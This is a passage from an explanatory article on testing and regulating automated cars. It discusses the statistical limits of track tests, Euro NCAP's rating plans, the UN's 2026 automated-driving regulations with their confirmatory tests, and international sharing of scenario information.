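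- **Each case adds independent evidence.** A car that stops for an obstacle from 50 km/h will almost certainly stop from 45 km/h too, so neighbouring cases tell the tester less than their number suggests.
- **The manufacturer did not prepare for those cases.** If it did, the car may do better in the sample than elsewhere.
- **The system stays the same.** A paper on artificial intelligence in vehicle safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes retraining as producing a new version of the system, which needs validating again. The count of passes would then restart from zero, unless the manufacturer could show that the earlier results still applied.

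An average can also hide poor performance in particular conditions. If 5 percent of conflicts happen at night in the rain, 77 random cases will include about four of them. Passing all four would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 53 percent in those conditions.

Simulation makes it practical to test thousands of cases, but an authority still has to check whether the real car behaves like the simulated one.

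### Do results predict safety on the road?

The evidence for the second premise is weak even for emergency braking. The systems clearly prevent rear-end crashes, but there is little evidence that cars with better track scores crash less. The exception is a finding that models which failed certain American tests did worse than average.

That finding suggests that track tests carry over most easily as a way to catch serious faults before a car enters traffic. If an automated car hits a clearly visible pedestrian on a dry track, an authority has good reason to keep it off the road, whatever other evidence the manufacturer offers. Passing the same test is much weaker evidence that the car is safe.

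Once automated cars are in use, authorities can measure their safety more directly than researchers could for emergency braking. An operator can record every kilometre its cars drive, so nobody has to use other crashes to infer how much the cars were on the road.

However, deaths are too rare to give a quick answer. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash every 200 million km on comparable roads. By the rule of three, automated cars would have to drive 600 million km without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that they were no worse. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 100,000 km a year, would need six years, and its software would probably change many times in that time.

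Regulators are therefore looking for earlier warning signs. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on such signs to the UN group that drafts the rules for automated driving. The researchers used SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary drivers, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

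These results come from human drivers, who often crash after following too closely. An automated car might always keep a safe distance and still hit a lorry it failed to recognise. Researchers would have to test the indicators again on automated cars before using them to compare systems.

### Who would act on a grade?

The third premise depends on people choosing cars partly for their ratings. Driverless taxi passengers choose a service rather than a car, and *Vision 2030* expects automated driving to shift the market from private owners towards fleets. Passengers might then pick an operator for its speed, reliability or app and lose interest in the vehicle's safety. Euro NCAP says this could make it harder to influence manufacturers.

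But fleets might respond more strongly to ratings than private buyers do. An operator with thousands of cars pays for its own crashes and could lose its permit after one bad crash. It also has engineers who can read a detailed report, and it can cancel a very large order if a model is rated badly.

This reply works best when the operator buys cars from independent manufacturers. A company that develops its own driving system is unlikely to replace it with a competitor's because of a rating. Pressure would then have to come from the cities that license the service, insurers or passengers. Euro NCAP's *Vision 2030* already planned a safety label for lorries that cities and road authorities could use in their access schemes, with separate information for city and motorway driving.

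A rating also needs data that outsiders can check. In 2022 Euro NCAP found little public information about the safety of self-driving cars. Companies such as Waymo, Uber and Zoox had applied voluntary standards based on various benchmarks. A common test would make the companies easier to compare, even if few passengers read the results.

A rating might be less needed if strict regulation came first. *Vision 2030* says authorities might copy aviation and demand standards so high that Euro NCAP's role becomes less necessary. In 2022, however, it described authorities as holding back for fear of stifling innovation.

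### What happens to the engagement score

A car without a driver has no driver engagement for Euro NCAP to measure. Euro NCAP's assisted driving grade counts the lower of the engagement and assistance scores, so a zero for engagement would penalise the car for lacking something it doesn't need. If Euro NCAP dropped the category, the grade would depend only on how well the car drives and how it copes with emergencies and failures.

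At Level 3, part of the category would still matter, because the system may hand control back to a person who has been doing something else. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stricter UN requirements for this handover in autumn 2026. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the main ones:

- The car gives a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and strengthens the warning if the person doesn't respond.
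- It suspends films and other activities that it allowed only because the system was driving.
- It checks that the person is physically able to operate the controls and has responded appropriately.
- If the person isn't ready in time, it cancels the handover and brings itself to a safer condition, such as a stop on the hard shoulder.

A laboratory could test each of these steps, and Euro NCAP already runs a similar test with an unresponsive driver. The results would measure how safely control passes between the car and the person, while the current score measures how well the car keeps the driver attentive.

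Driverless cars may also depend on people elsewhere. A British paper for the UN group distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person gives the car information while it keeps driving itself, from remote driving, in which the person takes over the driving. It suggests possible requirements for what the car does when the expected support doesn't arrive. A tester could check the car's response on a track by cutting the connection. But an authority would have to examine the operator to judge whether its control room can cope with fifty calls at once.

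### Track tests within the UN's rules

Euro NCAP's tests of emergency braking came years before the legal tests, which adopted many of the same details. For automated driving, the law has come before any Euro NCAP rating, and it relies much less on fixed tests.

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a separate agreement, including the United States. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

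Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December, although UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the member countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. The global regulation doesn't apply automatically. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of it, and must explain in writing if it can't.

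Both sets of rules require a manufacturer to have a safety management system, which is the set of procedures it uses to find and control risks throughout the product's life. They also require a safety case, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes as structured claims, arguments and evidence that the car is free from unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafting group's Japanese co-chair said in March that the rules rely more on these two elements and on monitoring cars in use than on strict test methods and pass marks.

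Track tests are therefore one source of evidence among several, each with its own blind spots:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the manufacturer | Whether the company looks for faults and corrects them | Faults that a careful company overlooks |
| Simulation | Behaviour across thousands of variations | Effects that the model leaves out |
| Track tests | How the real car handles dangerous conflicts | Situations that nobody thought to stage |
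| Road trials | Ordinary traffic and unplanned events | Rare conflicts |
| Monitoring in use | Actual crashes and near misses | Dangers that have not yet caused an incident |

Balcombe (2020), in *Certification of AVs*, presented an early concept in which testers would run most scenarios in simulation and repeat a small share on a track. If the real car behaved as the simulation predicted, they could trust the other simulated results more. This would apply only to similar situations, since a good match on dry tarmac is little evidence that the model represents fog correctly.

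The authority's own runs are called confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), under guidance that the European Commission proposed in April, the assessor would choose scenarios based on the automated function, its operational design domain and the safety case. The tests could be run in simulation and could cover conditions inside the domain, at its edge or beyond it. Testing beyond the domain makes sense because an automated car has to detect when it should not be driving.

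SAE, which defines the levels of automation, proposed that assessors could also ask for evidence on scenarios the manufacturer had not tested, or vary the ones it had used (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). Like Euro NCAP's robustness layers, such variations would make it harder to prepare a car for a known list of tests.

Under a procedure in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer whose system failed a confirmatory test would repeat the test rather than face automatic rejection. If the result was the same, the manufacturer would have to develop a remedy and show evidence for it. If the result was different, the two sides would discuss the discrepancy and agree on next steps. For emergency braking, by contrast, the law limits how many runs a car may fail. Discussion suits a complicated system whose failures may have several causes, but it gives a manufacturer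 more room to explain away a bad result.

### The case for and against fixed tests in law

Manufacturers could tune their cars to fixed legal tests for automated driving, and the tests would suit some operational design domains better than others. They could also become outdated quickly. Japan has asked the UN group to consider systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Their results can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash.

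Without fixed tests, though, two authorities could read the same safety case and reach different conclusions. Countries that apply Regulation No. 185 accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer could seek approval from the most lenient authority. A British paper from September also found that some requirements in the regulation have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. The UN has set up a workshop to help countries apply the rules in the same way. It first met on 15 October.

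China has chosen more detailed rules. On 30 July it published a compulsory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which applies to new types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. For example, if the user of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be capable of changing lanes to stop at the roadside, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A requirement this specific is well suited to a track test.

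The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) had already set the European Union's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Its legal basis is the General Safety Regulation, which also made emergency braking compulsory.

The UN's rules are also likely to change. A new drafting group is due to meet for the first time in The Hague on 7 December and has until January 2029 to propose amendments. The testing provisions are among the subjects under review. The FIA, a founding member of Euro NCAP, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning, not "the definitive validation of this technology". The fourth premise may therefore still partly come true, if authorities gather enough experience with confirmatory tests to agree on a common minimum.

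### Sharing information without sharing scenarios

A common minimum would be easier to write if countries had a shared collection of scenarios, but the UN has so far avoided creating one. Participants at a Paris workshop in November 2025 began by discussing a scenario database but ended up working on a tool for sharing information, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Scenario-based assessments*. Participants at a later workshop explicitly excluded a catalogue, scenarios for regulations and methods for deriving them.

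The result is a Task Force on Exchange of Scenario-Relevant Information, which holds its first meeting on 17 December 2026. Under the terms proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ESRI*, it has two years to propose how countries should structure, manage and publish information that helps others build scenarios. It may not propose scenarios for regulations, a regulatory database or requirements for using scenarios. It decides by consensus, so one country could block a proposal.

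Countries could still gain a lot from this exchange. If automated cars in one country repeatedly misread temporary road markings, authorities elsewhere could ask manufacturers for evidence on that problem before approving similar systems. But each authority would have to turn the information into its own test. With emergency braking, the drafters had Euro NCAP's scenarios and years of results from them, so they could see what share of cars would pass a proposed limit. The task force's limited mandate rules out building an equivalent for automated driving, at least for now.

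### What Euro NCAP plans and what it borrows

Euro NCAP's *Vision 2030* considered it too early to say whether the grading for assisted driving could extend to Level 3 systems. It suggested starting with the UN rule for automated lane keeping, which sets minimum tests for cars that drive themselves within a lane. Euro NCAP could compare such cars in unusual situations that those tests leave out. It already plays a similar role in emergency braking, where it rewards performance above a legal minimum.

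According to the paper, a single star rating would probably not suit every self-driving car. It instead proposed a voluntary safety assessment with published requirements. The assessment would cover collision avoidance, protection of occupants in unconventional seats, protection of people outside the car, and emergency response.

An important weakness of a voluntary assessment, compared with the present ratings, is that companies expecting a poor result could stay out. Euro NCAP can buy an ordinary car and test it without the manufacturer's consent, but it can't easily buy a robotaxi that its developer operates and never sells. Euro NCAP also wanted to tailor the scheme to the needs of self-driving companies and future operators, which might encourage them to take part but could make the assessment less independent.

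European research projects have tried to develop methods that ratings and approvals could share. HEADSTART, which the European Union funded from 2019, worked on combining simulation, track tests and road tests for connected and automated cars. Its intended users included developers, consumer testing programmes and approval authorities. SUNRISE, which began in 2022, built on that work with a common framework for safety assessment and access to several scenario databases. Even with shared scenarios and simulation tools, a rating would need higher thresholds than an approval.

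Euro NCAP is also borrowing from automated driving. Palao and colleagues see an opportunity to apply validation methods from automated driving to ordinary crash avoidance, because future driver assistance may contain AI whose behaviour is harder to predict from a few fixed cases. They also plan for manufacturers to declare the conditions in which a braking system works, which closely resembles declaring an operational design domain.

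These methods depend heavily on manufacturers' own evidence. Euro NCAP's robustness layers already have this weakness, and Euro NCAP wants to reduce it. The UN's rules for automated driving base approval on the manufacturer's own evidence.
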